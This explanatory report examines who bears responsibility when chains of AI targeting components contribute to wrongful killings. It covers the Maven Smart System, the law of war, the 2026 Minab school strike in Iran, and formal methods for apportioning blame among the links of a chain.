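# Who Is Responsible When a Chain of AI Components Leads to a Killing

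## What are the links in the chain, and what kinds of responsibility are there?

Armed forces find and attack targets in a sequence of steps that soldiers call the kill chain, though the term "targeting cycle" is more common in official documents. The sequence begins with the detection of a possible target and ends when staff assess the result of the strike. Software carries out a growing share of the steps. One program picks objects out of a video feed, another follows them from frame to frame, and a third proposes which of them to attack and with what weapon. Then a person, or in some weapons another program, commits to the attack.

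These programs seldom come from a single maker, and other people supply the data they run on. When such a chain kills someone it should not have killed, the candidates for responsibility are the keeper of the data, the maker of a component, the integrator who joined the components, the operator, the commander and the state. Philosophers call the difficulty of dividing blame among so many contributors the problem of many hands. Some fear a worse problem, a responsibility gap, in which nobody can fairly be blamed for a wrongful death.

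The best-documented chain of this kind is American and involves Maven Smart System, the US military's main targeting software. The system grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017 to bring AI to its troops. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, the United States used the system to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war in Iran, ten times what had been possible before.

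### From sensor to strike

The U.S. Air Force, in *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting*, divides the kill chain into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. To "fix" a target is to positively identify it and establish its position. To "target" it, in this narrow sense, is to choose a weapon, check the restrictions and obtain approval. These steps are for what the Air Force calls dynamic targeting, when the whole sequence may have to be finished in minutes. When there is time to plan, staff follow a slower cycle that starts from the commander's objectives. Intelligence agencies vet the information behind each proposed target. Staff then validate the target by checking whether it still matters and whether attacking it would comply with the law of war, and they are supposed to keep checking until the attack takes place. The slower cycle also produces the no-strike list,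 a register of places that forces must not attack.

Suppose a drone is filming a road at dusk when a truck appears with a long cylinder on its back. The truck may be a rocket launcher or a water tanker.

The video goes first to a perception module, software that detects and labels objects in sensor data. The module draws a box around a patch of the picture and gives it a label, such as "launcher", and usually a score for how strongly the patch resembles the module's training examples. In Maven the box is yellow, and a human analyst can confirm or reject the label. The module's output depends on the people who collected and labelled the training pictures, the developers who built the model, and the testers who measured how often it went wrong. The testers' measurements hold for conditions like those of the test. Assaad and Dorsey (2025), in *Designing Lawful Military AI*, consider it almost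 impossible to assemble a dataset that covers everything in an operating environment, and a battlefield is an especially disorderly one.

A tracking module takes the boxes from successive frames and determines which of them belong to the same object. Its output for a truck is a track, which contains the truck's past positions and an estimate of where it is heading. Tracking becomes harder when, for example, one truck drives under a bridge and two come out. If the track breaks, staff following Air Force doctrine return to the fix step and possibly to the find step, since they can no longer be sure that they are watching the vehicle they identified. The people involved in this link are the developers and testers of the tracker and the operators who decide where to point the sensors.

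The next link is the recommendation module, which combines the track with everything else on file. It may nominate the truck as a target, rank it against other targets, or propose how to strike it. In Maven, the user can compare the available aircraft and other weapons by time to strike, distance and fuel, and an algorithm ranks them. The version in use at US Central Command, which covers the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Someone has to keep each source up to date, and may fail to do so. The Air Force, for example, gives one team in its operations centre the job of updating the database of enemy forces, which targeting staff then use. The integrator also matters most at this stage, because a component that works well alone may receive data in a form or of a quality that its developer never expected. Palantir, a data company, is Maven's main integrator. A government agency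 has produced computer-vision models for it, and the AI company Anthropic has supplied its language model.

Next, at the decision stage, a commander, or an officer to whom the commander has delegated the authority, decides whether to attack. That person has the label, the track, the proposed weapon and an estimate of the harm to civilians. A legal adviser (in American usage a judge advocate) interprets the law of war and the rules of engagement, the directives that set out when forces may fight. The result is an order to a crew. When the data has not arrived by direct electronic transfer, the Air Force expects even the unit that receives the order to check the coordinates and the collateral damage considerations, so the last human check may come after the order has been given.

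The number of people involved is changing fast. CSIS reports that in exercises in 2023 and 2024, a targeting cell of roughly 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a celebrated cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had more than 2,000 staff. Those who remain may have had little time to learn the system. In *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system into training* (2026), the U.S. Army described plans for a standard eight-hour course.

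Upstream contributors are all the people whose work enters the chain before the decision stage, and most of them never see the truck. Assaad and Dorsey divide the life of a military AI system into planning, design, development and deployment. Much of the work in the first three stages may be years old by the time the drone takes off.

### Decision support and autonomous weapons

In the story so far, a person ordered the strike. The software was an AI decision-support system, which informs a human decision to use force but doesn't carry out the attack. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. Blanchard and Bruun (2025) compare the two in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, written for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. They point out that autonomous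 weapons work only in the phase where the attack happens. People decide in advance what types of target the weapon may hit, and the weapon applies that general decision to a particular truck. Decision support can be used at almost any stage, from drawing up target lists to assessing damage afterwards. An autonomous weapon that misidentifies the tanker fires, whereas a decision-support system's mistake leads to an attack only if a person accepts it and acts on it.

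Decision support influences a strike even when a human makes the final decision. The officer at the end of the chain picks from what the chain presents, and may never look at a truck that the module ranks fortieth. Filtering is the purpose of these systems, as Blanchard and Bruun observe, so they can distort judgement when they work as designed as well as when they malfunction. The risk grows with speed, since a faster cycle leaves less time to discover nearby civilians, and with automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. At the extreme, the officer approves whatever appears on the screen, and the support system is in effect an autonomous weapon. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024) warn in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* against taking the word "support" at face value, because some of these systems seem to weaken human judgement. They also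 note that armed forces used computerised aids for decades before AI. A program that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed is also a decision-support system, but it causes little concern. Newer systems differ in that they extract patterns from large amounts of data, often in ways their users cannot follow.

Sometimes a system's settings determine which of the two categories it falls into. The American Patriot air-defence missile has a manual mode, where the operator engages the target, and an "auto-fire" mode, where the system does. Palantir's software seems to allow a similar range. Rozouvan's *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting*, written after interviews with the company in May 2026, describes a configuration in which a human approves the target and the software then connects sensor to weapon. In one example, the targeting message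 goes straight to an aircraft's fire-control computer, and the pilot confirms by releasing the missile. An investigator therefore learns rather little from knowing which product was in use, and must also know how the unit had configured it, who had authority to stop it, and how many seconds they had. The category still matters for some legal purposes, such as the Article 36 review, the legal check that a treaty requires for new weapons.

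### Three rules of the law of war

The law of war, or international humanitarian law, binds both sides in a conflict, whoever started it. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, sets out the three rules that matter most for targeting. These rules are also customary law, so they bind states that never ratified the Protocol, such as the United States.

*Distinction* allows attackers to target only combatants and military objectives, and civilians only while they take a direct part in the fighting. *Proportionality* forbids an attack on a lawful target if the civilian harm that the attacker should expect would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. The duty to take *precautions in attack* requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, to choose means and methods that spare civilians as far as possible,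 and to call off the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the civilian harm would be excessive.

Each of these draws on the output of some module. Distinction concerns whether the truck is a launcher, and the perception module has supplied a label. Proportionality concerns who else is on the road, and the screen shows some estimate of civilian presence. The duty of precautions also covers checking the label and the estimate. Assaad and Dorsey insist that commanders keep that duty whatever technology they use. It is harder to say how much checking is feasible in the minutes available.

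### Five meanings of "responsible"

Deborah Johnson's encyclopedia article *Responsibility* retells the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's story of a sea captain who got drunk every night of a voyage and lost his ship. The captain was responsible for the safety of his passengers because that was his job. He was responsible for the loss of the ship because he caused it, though he blamed the winter storms. One court found him criminally responsible, another held him liable for the loss of life and property, and he was morally responsible for the deaths. "Responsible" means something different in each case, which is easy to miss because every meaning applies to the captain. In a kill chain, these kinds of responsibility often fall on different people.

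Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023) rework Hart's scheme for AI systems in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* and give conditions for each sense of responsibility. They split legal liability into criminal and civil, which brings the number of senses to five.

*Causing a harm.* Porter and colleagues count someone as a cause if their contribution was a necessary element of a set of conditions that together sufficed for the outcome. It need not be the most important cause. The label "launcher" passes this test if the label, the track, the order and a working missile were together enough to destroy the truck, and the other three would not have been enough without the label. Many people pass this test, so it is a poor guide to blame.

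*Holding a duty* is a kind of responsibility that comes with a role. A tester must test, for example, and a commander must verify. It is forward-looking, so someone can hold a duty even if nothing has gone wrong. Porter and colleagues consider a duty fair if it is clear, achievable with the support available, and free of conflict with the person's other duties. An analyst who must review each label carefully and also clear a hundred an hour does not have a fair duty.

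A person *deserves blame* only if they helped cause the harm, could have acted otherwise, could reasonably have foreseen the consequences, and fell short of a moral duty or of the care we expect of one another.

*Criminal guilt* normally requires both a prohibited act and a guilty mind, which means intention, knowledge, or recklessness. Recklessness is consciously accepting a serious risk that the harm will occur. Superiors can also be criminally liable for failing to prevent or punish their subordinates' crimes, which is called command responsibility.

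*Owing compensation.* Civil liability often rests on negligence, where a claimant must show a duty of care, a breach of that duty, and harm that the breach caused and the duty covered. It can also arise without fault, as it does for makers of defective products in many countries. Porter and colleagues list causation as a necessary condition of liability, but this is slightly too simple, because an employer may have to pay for harm that an employee caused. *What's my role?* (2024), a paper on modelling responsibility for safety-critical AI, accordingly allows for liability without any causal contribution by the liable party.

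Software can bear very little responsibility for a killing. It can be a cause of the death, and engineers can assign it a task, but no legal system recognises an AI system as a legal person, so courts cannot convict it and victims cannot sue it. Porter and colleagues argue that it is not a moral agent either, since it cannot choose to act otherwise than it does, though this claim is more open to dispute than the legal one. *Hart and Feinberg on Responsibility* (Gardner, 2008) instead grounds responsibility in the ability to answer for oneself by offering a justification or an excuse. A language model inside a targeting system can produce a fluent justification, but Gardner's account concerns the reasons that actually guided an action, and a plausible paragraph generated afterwards does not prove what those were. Even if software could be morally responsible, it could not pay compensation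 or be imprisoned, so any useful answer will name people or institutions.

One of the institutions is the state, whose liability for breaches of international law by its organs and agents is called state responsibility. Under Article 91 of the Protocol, reproduced by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) in *Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions of 1949 (Article 91)*, a party that violates the rules must pay compensation "if the case demands" and is responsible for "all acts committed by persons forming part of its armed forces". There must have been a violation, but nobody has to identify a guilty individual first.

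Now suppose the truck was a water tanker with a family in the cab. The perception module mislabelled it because the training pictures included hardly any tankers. A contractor's employee had assembled those pictures competently and to the specification she received. The tester who was supposed to try the module on civilian vehicles asked for two more weeks, but his manager, who knew why he wanted them, refused and delivered the software. On the night, a second drone was free to take a closer look, but each member of the targeting cell assumed that someone else had sent it.

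The employee, like all the others, is a cause of the deaths, but she did nothing wrong. The tester had the duty to test. Most of the blame for the untested module belongs to the manager, and some belongs to the cell. A court might convict nobody, because the officer who gave the order meant to hit a launcher and the manager took a risk long before anyone knew about this truck. The state still owes compensation if the failure to send the second drone breached the duty of precautions. But it may not owe it to the family's surviving relatives, because the traditional rules, as the ICRC explains in its online casebook, give individual victims no right to claim it.

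## What failed in the Minab school strike?

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. The New York Times (2026) reported eleven days later that a preliminary military inquiry held the United States responsible. American forces had struck the school by mistake while attacking the naval base next door. American agencies had kept the building on file for years, and the file was out of date, whereas in the tanker example a perception module made a new mistake about a moving vehicle.

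As of early December 2026, the Pentagon had shown no sign of publishing its full investigation. Satellite images, videos, witnesses and a United Nations inquiry give a fairly clear picture of what happened on the ground. The public's knowledge of what happened inside the American chain comes almost entirely from officials who spoke to journalists anonymously, some of whom may have had an interest in where the blame fell.

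### The strike and the dead

The provincial governor said the strike happened at about 10:45 in the morning, roughly an hour after the bombing of Iran began. Abdollah Karyanipak, a father interviewed for the Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026), gave a later time. He said the school had phoned parents to collect their children, and that he arrived around 11:20 and was waiting at the front door when the first missile hit. He heard two more blasts within seconds. His sons, aged seven and eight, died. A local media organisation with government ties sat in on the interview, but the newspaper verified a video from near the entrance that shows at least four plumes of smoke.

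The evidence that the missiles were American is strong. The New York Times verified a video of a Tomahawk cruise missile striking the base beside the school that day, and the United States is the only country in the war that uses Tomahawks. Israel denied any part in the strike. President Trump at first blamed Iran, and in July he suggested, without offering evidence, that images of American missile fragments at the site might be AI-generated.

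Counts of the dead differ, but in all of them most were children. *UN Inquiry Finds US Strike on Minab, Iran, That Killed 123 Children* (Zhang, 2026), an article on the UN fact-finding mission's report, gives 123 children under 13 and over 160 people in total. The mission concluded that the strike was a war crime. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) includes Iranian state media's toll of 168 children and 14 teachers. In a U.S. Senate letter (2026), senators cited reports of about 120 children and at least 175 people in all, which would make the strike the US military's largest civilian casualty incident since 1991. Airwars' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike* describes how the research group worked through open sources for months and published the names and ages of the dead, including more than 100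 schoolchildren. A count by name is probably a minimum.

### A naval building becomes a school

The school building once belonged to a compound of the navy of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. Its conversion took years and was visible in satellite images. The New York Times compared these images and found that a fence went up between the building and the base between 2013 and 2016. The Washington Post, working with outside experts, dated the wall to 2015 and the separate entrances to between mid-2015 and early 2016. The watchtowers near the building disappeared, three public entrances opened, and someone painted a sports field on the asphalt and covered the walls in blue and pink. It is unclear when the first pupils arrived. The school could also be found without satellite images, since Reuters came across it in Iranian business listings, according to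 Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*.

The base stayed on the same block, so there was a military target in the area. People familiar with the strike gave the Washington Post different accounts of what American planners thought the school was. One said the planners had identified the building as a factory and approved it as a target. Another said an arms depot in the same area was on the target list, but did not know whether the missile had missed its target or the planners had mistaken the school for the depot.

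In the simplest account, reported by The New York Times, the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which supplies the armed forces with intelligence on foreign militaries, sent Central Command a "target coding" that labelled the school building itself as a military target. Officers at Central Command then created the coordinates from the agency's outdated data. If that is right, the missile landed where the planners had aimed it, and better weapons or better aim would not have spared the school.

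### A correction in the wrong system

In 2019, an American analyst noticed that the site looked different and recorded this using a digital intelligence tool that had no link to the official database from which the military develops its targets. A *Los Angeles Times* story, apparently based on Bloomberg's reporting, described the note, and The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* retells the story's findings. Bloomberg reported on the note again in September. In July, CNN reported a similar detail from a source who said that a separate surveillance tool had picked up the changes and that the findings never reached the database. This account therefore probably rests on reporting by two newsrooms, Bloomberg and CNN, whose sources may overlap.

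The central database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on staff typing in updates. A more automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule, and the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, pointed out long-standing defects in 2020. At least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to MIDB. According to the *Los Angeles Times*, staff reviewed the Minab building several times, but nobody corrected the entry.

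One agency is responsible for keeping each entry in the target database current, but it is unclear which agency was responsible for Minab's. It was probably either the DIA or Central Command's intelligence staff, a person familiar with the process told the Washington Post. The same person thought the volume of targets could have overwhelmed the analysts. Iran's navy had also been a low priority for the DIA, according to The New York Times, because the agency concentrated on Iranian missiles and on China and North Korea. When the DIA's data is old, intelligence officers are supposed to check it against imagery from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. Investigators were examining the work of all three organizations.

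The Decoder, citing *The New York Times*, reports that the images used for targeting were seven years old, which dates them to about 2019. But according to Bloomberg's investigation, commercial images from 2018 already showed painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. If both dates are right, even the old images showed a school, so their age does not explain the mistake. Either nobody examined them closely, or the database label was given more weight than the images.

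Errors of this kind are older than AI. In 1999, during the Kosovo war, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The CIA had relied on outdated maps and wrongly identified the building as the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency, and military planners assumed that the CIA had verified the target. George Tenet, then the CIA's director, told Congress that database maintenance had suffered because the CIA's workforce was "spread thin".

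### Warnings that commanders bypassed

Large target databases normally contain out-of-date information, so the Pentagon's target-development platform generates alerts when intelligence is old and needs to be verified again. In July, CNN reported that senior commanders had received such warnings about targets in Iran, bypassed them, and approved the strikes anyway, including the one that hit the school. About a week later, CNN's Cohen reported in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that, according to two sources, the commanders had bypassed the warnings for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets for the start of the war, and that this decision contributed directly to the strike on the school.

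This is the most serious allegation in the case for deciding responsibility, because an officer who reads that a record is stale and goes ahead has accepted a risk, while one who never learns it is stale has at most been careless. But the allegation rests on anonymous sources, and the reports do not establish whether a commander saw an alert about the Minab entry in particular or a general warning that much of the Iranian list was old. If the warning was general, the decision to go ahead would have covered hundreds of targets at once, without considering any building individually.

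### What Maven and Claude did

*AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, according to senior officials, the Pentagon relied on Maven Smart System to identify high-priority targets in Iran and to help choose the weapons. The system supported almost all of the 13,500 American strikes, according to *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (Hudson, 2026), which cites Reuters. People familiar with the system told the Washington Post that Maven suggested targets, issued coordinates and ranked the targets by importance during the planning of the campaign.

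The school therefore very probably passed through Maven, but Maven did not necessarily find it. The United States had compiled lists of Iranian targets for decades, and a former senior defence official told the Washington Post that he would be surprised if the site was not already on one. Planners added hundreds of locations in the last weeks before the war, and it is not clear whether the school was one of them. Albergotti's sources thought the compound would have been a deliberate target, meaning one that staff select in advance. Most likely, the recommendation module took in an old entry, ranked it and passed it on.

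Maven's record at recognising objects, which its critics often cite, has little bearing on Minab, because the school's label came from the database. No public account describes a perception module labelling the school. Maven was roughly 60% accurate, against 84% for human analysts, and below 30% accurate in bad weather or poor visibility, according to Pentagon figures that Bloomberg published in 2024 and Air Force Times later repeated.

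Claude, Anthropic's language model, ran inside the American version of Maven while Anthropic and the government were in court over the limits Anthropic sets on its use. Reports differ on what it did. The Decoder, drawing on earlier reports, reported that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times reported that it works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest for intelligence officers, but does not directly create targets. Albergotti describes a narrower job, scanning and summarising documents. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* concluded that a chatbot apparently played no decisive part in choosing targets. None of these reports describes any Claude output about the Minab site. A summary that left out the school, or one that mentioned it but went unread, would matter a great deal, and the logs would show it. Anthropic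 and Palantir declined to comment to the Washington Post.

### Human error or misplaced trust?

In March, officials told The New York Times that a common wartime human error, not new technology, had probably caused the strike. A week later, Albergotti reported that former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign blamed analysts who had missed the changes in the satellite images or failed to record the school in the database. He argued that AI would probably not have made the error, because it can take in far more information than the analysts did, and that a simple internet search could have prevented the disaster.

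In September, Bloomberg published an investigation based on accounts from officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased review, who listed flawed intelligence, outdated imagery, staff cuts and overreliance on AI as contributing causes. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises Bloomberg's findings, though its headline overstates them. Some staff at Central Command had reportedly expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence of the kind on file for Minab, but it didn't.

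Bloomberg's sources were better placed than those for the March stories, because they had taken part in a review that was still unfinished when those stories appeared. The two accounts also conflict less than their headlines suggest. Some people failed to correct the record, and others downstream did not check it because they believed that software was doing so. The second mistake resembles automation bias, except that the staff took the absence of an alert as a sign that the target was sound. Albergotti's point about how much AI can read is fair, but a system with that capacity was already in the chain, and it could help only if someone had built the check and connected the data.

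CNN's report that the target-development platform was producing warnings is hard to reconcile with staff thinking that nothing was wrong. The alerts may have appeared in the database software but never carried over into Maven, or senior commanders may have seen them while the staff below did not. The published accounts do not establish which happened, and the answer would shift much of the blame. The integrator and the officials who wrote the requirements would be responsible for a missing connection between the two programs, while a commander would be responsible for warnings that he or she received but did not pass on.

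Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. The first claim is hard to dispute, because government agencies own the records. Whether the software was at fault depends on what the company had promised, which no public document shows. If its contract or its training gave staff reason to think that Maven screened for stale intelligence, the company shares responsibility for that belief. If staff assumed it on their own, the fault lies with whoever trained and supervised them.

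After the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that recheck the underlying intelligence, look for anything that would disqualify a target, and flag errors and inconsistencies that human reviewers missed. The update makes it hard to argue that such a check was impractical in February, though it doesn't prove that Palantir was to blame. It also leaves open whether anyone at the Pentagon had asked for one. Some targeting experts told the *Los Angeles Times* that they would like targets automatically compared with public services such as Google Maps, with anomalies sent to a human. By November, Palantir's emphasis on civilian protection was the subject of TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026).

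### The people who might have looked again

Bloomberg's investigation, as summarised by Erfan, found that under Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth the Pentagon had dismantled most of its units for preventing civilian harm and cut their staff by about 90%, to fewer than 20 people across the department. It also found that Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one, and that no civilian-harm official reviewed the Minab site before the strike. Bryant, a former special operations targeting specialist who had been a senior adviser in the Pentagon's programme for reducing civilian harm just over a year before the strike, told ProPublica he could not help thinking about what might have been. Ten reviewers could not have examined every target, but they might have asked for a list of the sites near schools, which is where a specialist would start.

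Reviewers also normally check planned targets again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike, Albergotti's sources told him. If they had noticed something odd, they could have asked for computer vision software to compare old and new satellite images pixel by pixel. It is unclear whether anyone did. The comparison would have been a good, inexpensive use of a perception module.

The *Los Angeles Times* could not establish whether Central Command had vetted the targets, a step that is optional under current doctrine. One former senior intelligence official considered it unthinkable that a commander would skip vetting before the first day of a campaign. Central Command did review its targets before the war, but a review can confirm that a naval base is worth attacking without anyone checking whether a given building is still part of it.

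Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led Project Maven in its first years, told the *Los Angeles Times* that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also described targeting as a dying career field that had declined during two decades of counterterrorism. As early as 2017 he could barely find people for the work. So the command responsible for checking had too few people trained to do it.

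The pace of the campaign made all of this worse. The opening day's more than 1,000 targets work out to about one every 86 seconds, but staff had prepared planned targets beforehand, so that figure does not measure the time anyone spent on the school. The time pressure came earlier, while staff were preparing the target lists. An order for an extensive assault arrived in the last days of February, Bloomberg reported, and Maven helped staff cut work on the lists from hours to minutes. Three people familiar with the vetting process told the Washington Post that older targets may have gone without fresh vetting because of this time pressure.

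Time pressure is a weaker excuse here than for a crew under fire, whose enemy leaves it only seconds to decide. The United States and Israel chose the date on which the war began, and the building could not move. A commander short of analysts could have left the targets with old intelligence for the second week. The strongest counterargument is that surprise is worth most on the first day, and the neighbouring base belonged to a navy that could attack shipping. That is a reason to strike the base early, but it does not explain why nobody had time to find out which buildings were still part of it.

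Maven may have contributed most through this change of scale. The 1999 bombing shows that a stale record can lead to deaths without any AI, but a staff that can process only a hundred targets a day has to choose among candidates and may never get to the doubtful ones. The change of scale may not have mattered here, since a Revolutionary Guard naval base might well have been on a shorter list.

A person approved the target at the end of the chain. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said in March that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". A former senior defence official told the Washington Post that legal advisers review each nomination and that a three-star commander usually approves it, or someone higher if the target is sensitive. The name of the officer who approved this target is not public. It is also not known whether that officer's screen showed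 the age of the intelligence or a recent photograph, or only a name, a set of coordinates and a rank.

### What happened after the strike

Within a week of the strike, analysts had finished the first two stages of the damage assessment, which pointed to American responsibility. According to Cohen's sources, by early July nobody had ordered the third stage, in which analysts, usually at the DIA, review all the relevant intelligence. The sources called this unprecedented for a strike of this importance and suspected a political reason. A year earlier, a third-stage DIA assessment had contradicted Trump's claim to have "obliterated" Iran's nuclear facilities, and the agency's director had lost his job afterwards.

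A US official gave CNN a different explanation, saying that the formal investigation replaced the third stage because the case needed a body independent of the agencies that might have been at fault. The investigating general, who came from outside Central Command, submitted a report in April. The official said the delay since then was due to the need to look further into failures that went back years and involved many layers.

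This plausibly describes the failures, but it does not explain the secrecy. According to Cohen's sources, Central Command shared what investigators had learned from interviews with only a handful of officers, while other commanders were still choosing targets in Iran from the same databases. In October, Bloomberg reported that Hegseth's advisers had told staff the investigation's report would not be published until after the 3 November midterm elections at the earliest, although it had been nearly finished for months. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) was among the articles that brought the story to a wider public.

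### Who could have caught it

At every link before the last, at least one person or office could have taken the school off the list or stopped the strike.

| Link | Failure | Who could have caught it |
|---|---|---|
| Image analysis | An analyst recorded the change in 2019 in a tool with no connection to the target database | The analyst's supervisors; the agencies that ran the two systems and never joined them |
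| Target database | The entry still had the school down as a military target | The DIA or Central Command's intelligence staff, whichever kept the entry; the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, with newer images |
| Re-verification alerts | Senior commanders bypassed warnings about old intelligence, according to CNN's sources | Those commanders |
| Recommendation module | Maven did not flag the stale file, though some staff expected it to, according to Bloomberg's sources | Palantir and the officials who set Maven's requirements; the staff who relied on a check they had not confirmed |
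| Civilian-harm review | No specialist looked at the site | Hegseth, who ordered the cuts; Central Command's leaders, who could have given the task to others |
| Vetting and final review | Reviewers missed the school, or nobody carried out the vetting | Targeting staff and legal advisers, with a current photograph or a map search |
| Decision stage | An unnamed officer approved the target | That officer, by asking how old the intelligence was |
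| Assessment | Nobody had ordered the third-stage review by early July, and the findings stayed secret | Central Command and the Pentagon's leaders, too late for Minab but in time for later strikes |

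## How does an error travel down the chain, and can shares of it be calculated?

At Minab, an out-of-date database entry reached the decision stage because nobody removed it at any later step. A perception module's mistakes can survive in the same way, and they often change form as they pass down the chain. By the time an officer sees the result, it may look more certain than it was at any earlier step.

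### How errors combine

The perception module labels the truck on the road at dusk "launcher" with a score of 0.55 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the module passes on the label without the score, the recommendation module and the officer receive exactly what they would have received for a truck that scored 0.99. Engineers can pass the score along, but it helps only if it is calibrated, meaning that about 55% of all trucks that score 0.55 turn out to be launchers. A module that was calibrated in daytime tests may lose its calibration at dusk.

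The module reported a launcher because its score for the object passed a threshold that someone had chosen. With a lower threshold, the module catches more launchers but also flags more water tankers. The right setting depends on how bad it is to miss a launcher compared with killing a family in a tanker, which is not an engineering question. A developer may still settle it long before the war, and the officer may never learn the number. Douer and Meyer, two engineers at Tel Aviv University, point out in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) that designers and operators may put different values on the same outcomes.

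A tracking module can attach a correct label to the wrong vehicle. Suppose a launcher and a tanker drive under a bridge together, and the tracker swaps them when they come out. Engineers call this an identity switch. The perception module labeled both trucks correctly, and each box on the screen still surrounds a truck. But the tanker now has the launcher's label and history, which might include an earlier stop at a missile depot. A test that checked only the position of the boxes would miss the error.

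Sources can also seem to corroborate each other when they share a single origin. Suppose a drone video leads to a flag on a truck, an analyst who has watched the same video writes a report, and a clerk enters the report in a database. The recommendation module then has what look like three pieces of evidence pointing to the truck, all from one video. In a system with as many data sources as Maven, it is hard to see which sources derive from which.

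### Ten thousand vehicles

In an invented example, 10,000 vehicles use the roads under the drones, and 50 of them are military. The detector catches 95% of the military vehicles and wrongly flags 2% of the civilian ones. On average it flags 47.5 military vehicles and 199 civilian ones, so only about 19% of its flags are right. Civilian vehicles outnumber military ones by 199 to 1, so even a small error rate produces more false flags than true ones.

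The flags go to a recommendation module, which passes 90% of the true ones. If it passes 10% of the false ones, it nominates about 43 military vehicles and 20 civilian ones, and 68% of its nominations are right. But if it makes the same mistakes as the detector, perhaps because their makers used similar training pictures, and passes 50% of the false flags, it nominates about 100 civilian vehicles and only 30% of its nominations are right.

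Finally, an officer reviews the nominations, approves all the right ones and rejects 20% of the wrong ones.

| | Recommender passes 10% of false flags | Recommender passes 50% of false flags |
|---|---|---|
| Military vehicles nominated | 43 | 43 |
| Civilian vehicles nominated | 20 | 100 |
| Share of nominations that are right | 68% | 30% |
| Civilian vehicles the officer approves | 16 | 80 |
| Share of approved targets that are right | 73% | 35% |

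The officer improves the results slightly in both columns, but the blind spot has a much larger effect. To bring the number of civilian vehicles back down from 80 to 16, the officer would have to reject 84% of the wrong nominations instead of 20%, and automation bias makes that unlikely.

Both columns could describe the same recommendation module with the same test certificate. A tester who ran it on false flags from a different detector might honestly measure 10%. The 50% shows up only when someone runs the two modules together on the kind of vehicles that fool the detector. The integrator is usually best placed to do that, since the makers may not have access to each other's products.

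Counting one source twice can greatly overstate the chance that a vehicle is military. With the same figures, that chance is 0.5% before any flag and 19% after the detector flags the vehicle. A second flag, from an equally good detector that makes its mistakes independently, would raise it to 92%. If the second flag is only a copy of the first, the chance is still 19%, but a program that treats the copy as independent will report 92%.

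### Measuring each link's share

Suppose one of the 80 was the tanker with the family in the cab. The detector wrongly flagged it, the recommendation module passed the flag, and the officer approved the attack. If any of these three links had worked, the family would have lived.

A natural way to test whether something caused an outcome is to imagine the world without it. In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern show the difficulty with this test using an election that a candidate wins 11–0. No single vote made a difference, since the candidate would still have won 10–1 if any one voter had switched sides. Yet it would be odd to conclude that nobody's vote caused the victory. Chockler and Halpern therefore count how many other things would have to change before a given vote became decisive. If five other voters switched sides, the result would be 6–5, and each remaining vote for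 the winner would be decisive. They define the degree of responsibility as 1/(k+1), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed. A voter in the 11–0 election scores 1/6, a winning voter in a 6–5 election scores 1, and something that is not a cause scores 0.

In the tanker case, each of the three links was already decisive, so k is 0 and each scores 1. The scores add up to 3, so they cannot be shares of a whole. They come closer to measuring how much backup the system had. Chockler and Halpern suggest using the score this way to find weak points in a design, since the failure of a component that scores 1 changes the outcome by itself.

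One can divide the harm itself using the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to split a coalition's gains among its members. If the links fail one at a time, a link's share is the fraction of all possible orders in which its failure completes the conditions for the death. When the death happens only after three links have all failed, the last one to fail completes the conditions. Three links can fail in six orders, and each link comes last in two of them, so each gets a 1/3 share.

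The two measures also differ when part of the chain has a substitute. Suppose the truck was also in an old database of launchers, and either the database entry or the detector's flag alone would have put it on the officer's list.

| What it took for the strike to happen | Chockler and Halpern's score | Shapley share |
|---|---|---|
| Detector, recommender and officer all fail | 1 for each | 1/3 for each |
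| Officer fails, and so does either the detector or the database | Officer 1, detector 1/2, database 1/2 | Officer 2/3, detector 1/6, database 1/6 |

Shapley shares depend on how one counts the links, even though they look like what a court or a compensation fund would want. Suppose two companies had each built half of the recommendation module, and both halves had to fail. Each of the four links would then have a share of 1/4. The officer's share would fall from 1/3 to 1/4 because of how a contractor had organised its work, though the officer had done the same thing. A manufacturer could subcontract to reduce each company's share. Chockler and Halpern's scores would not change if the module were split this way.

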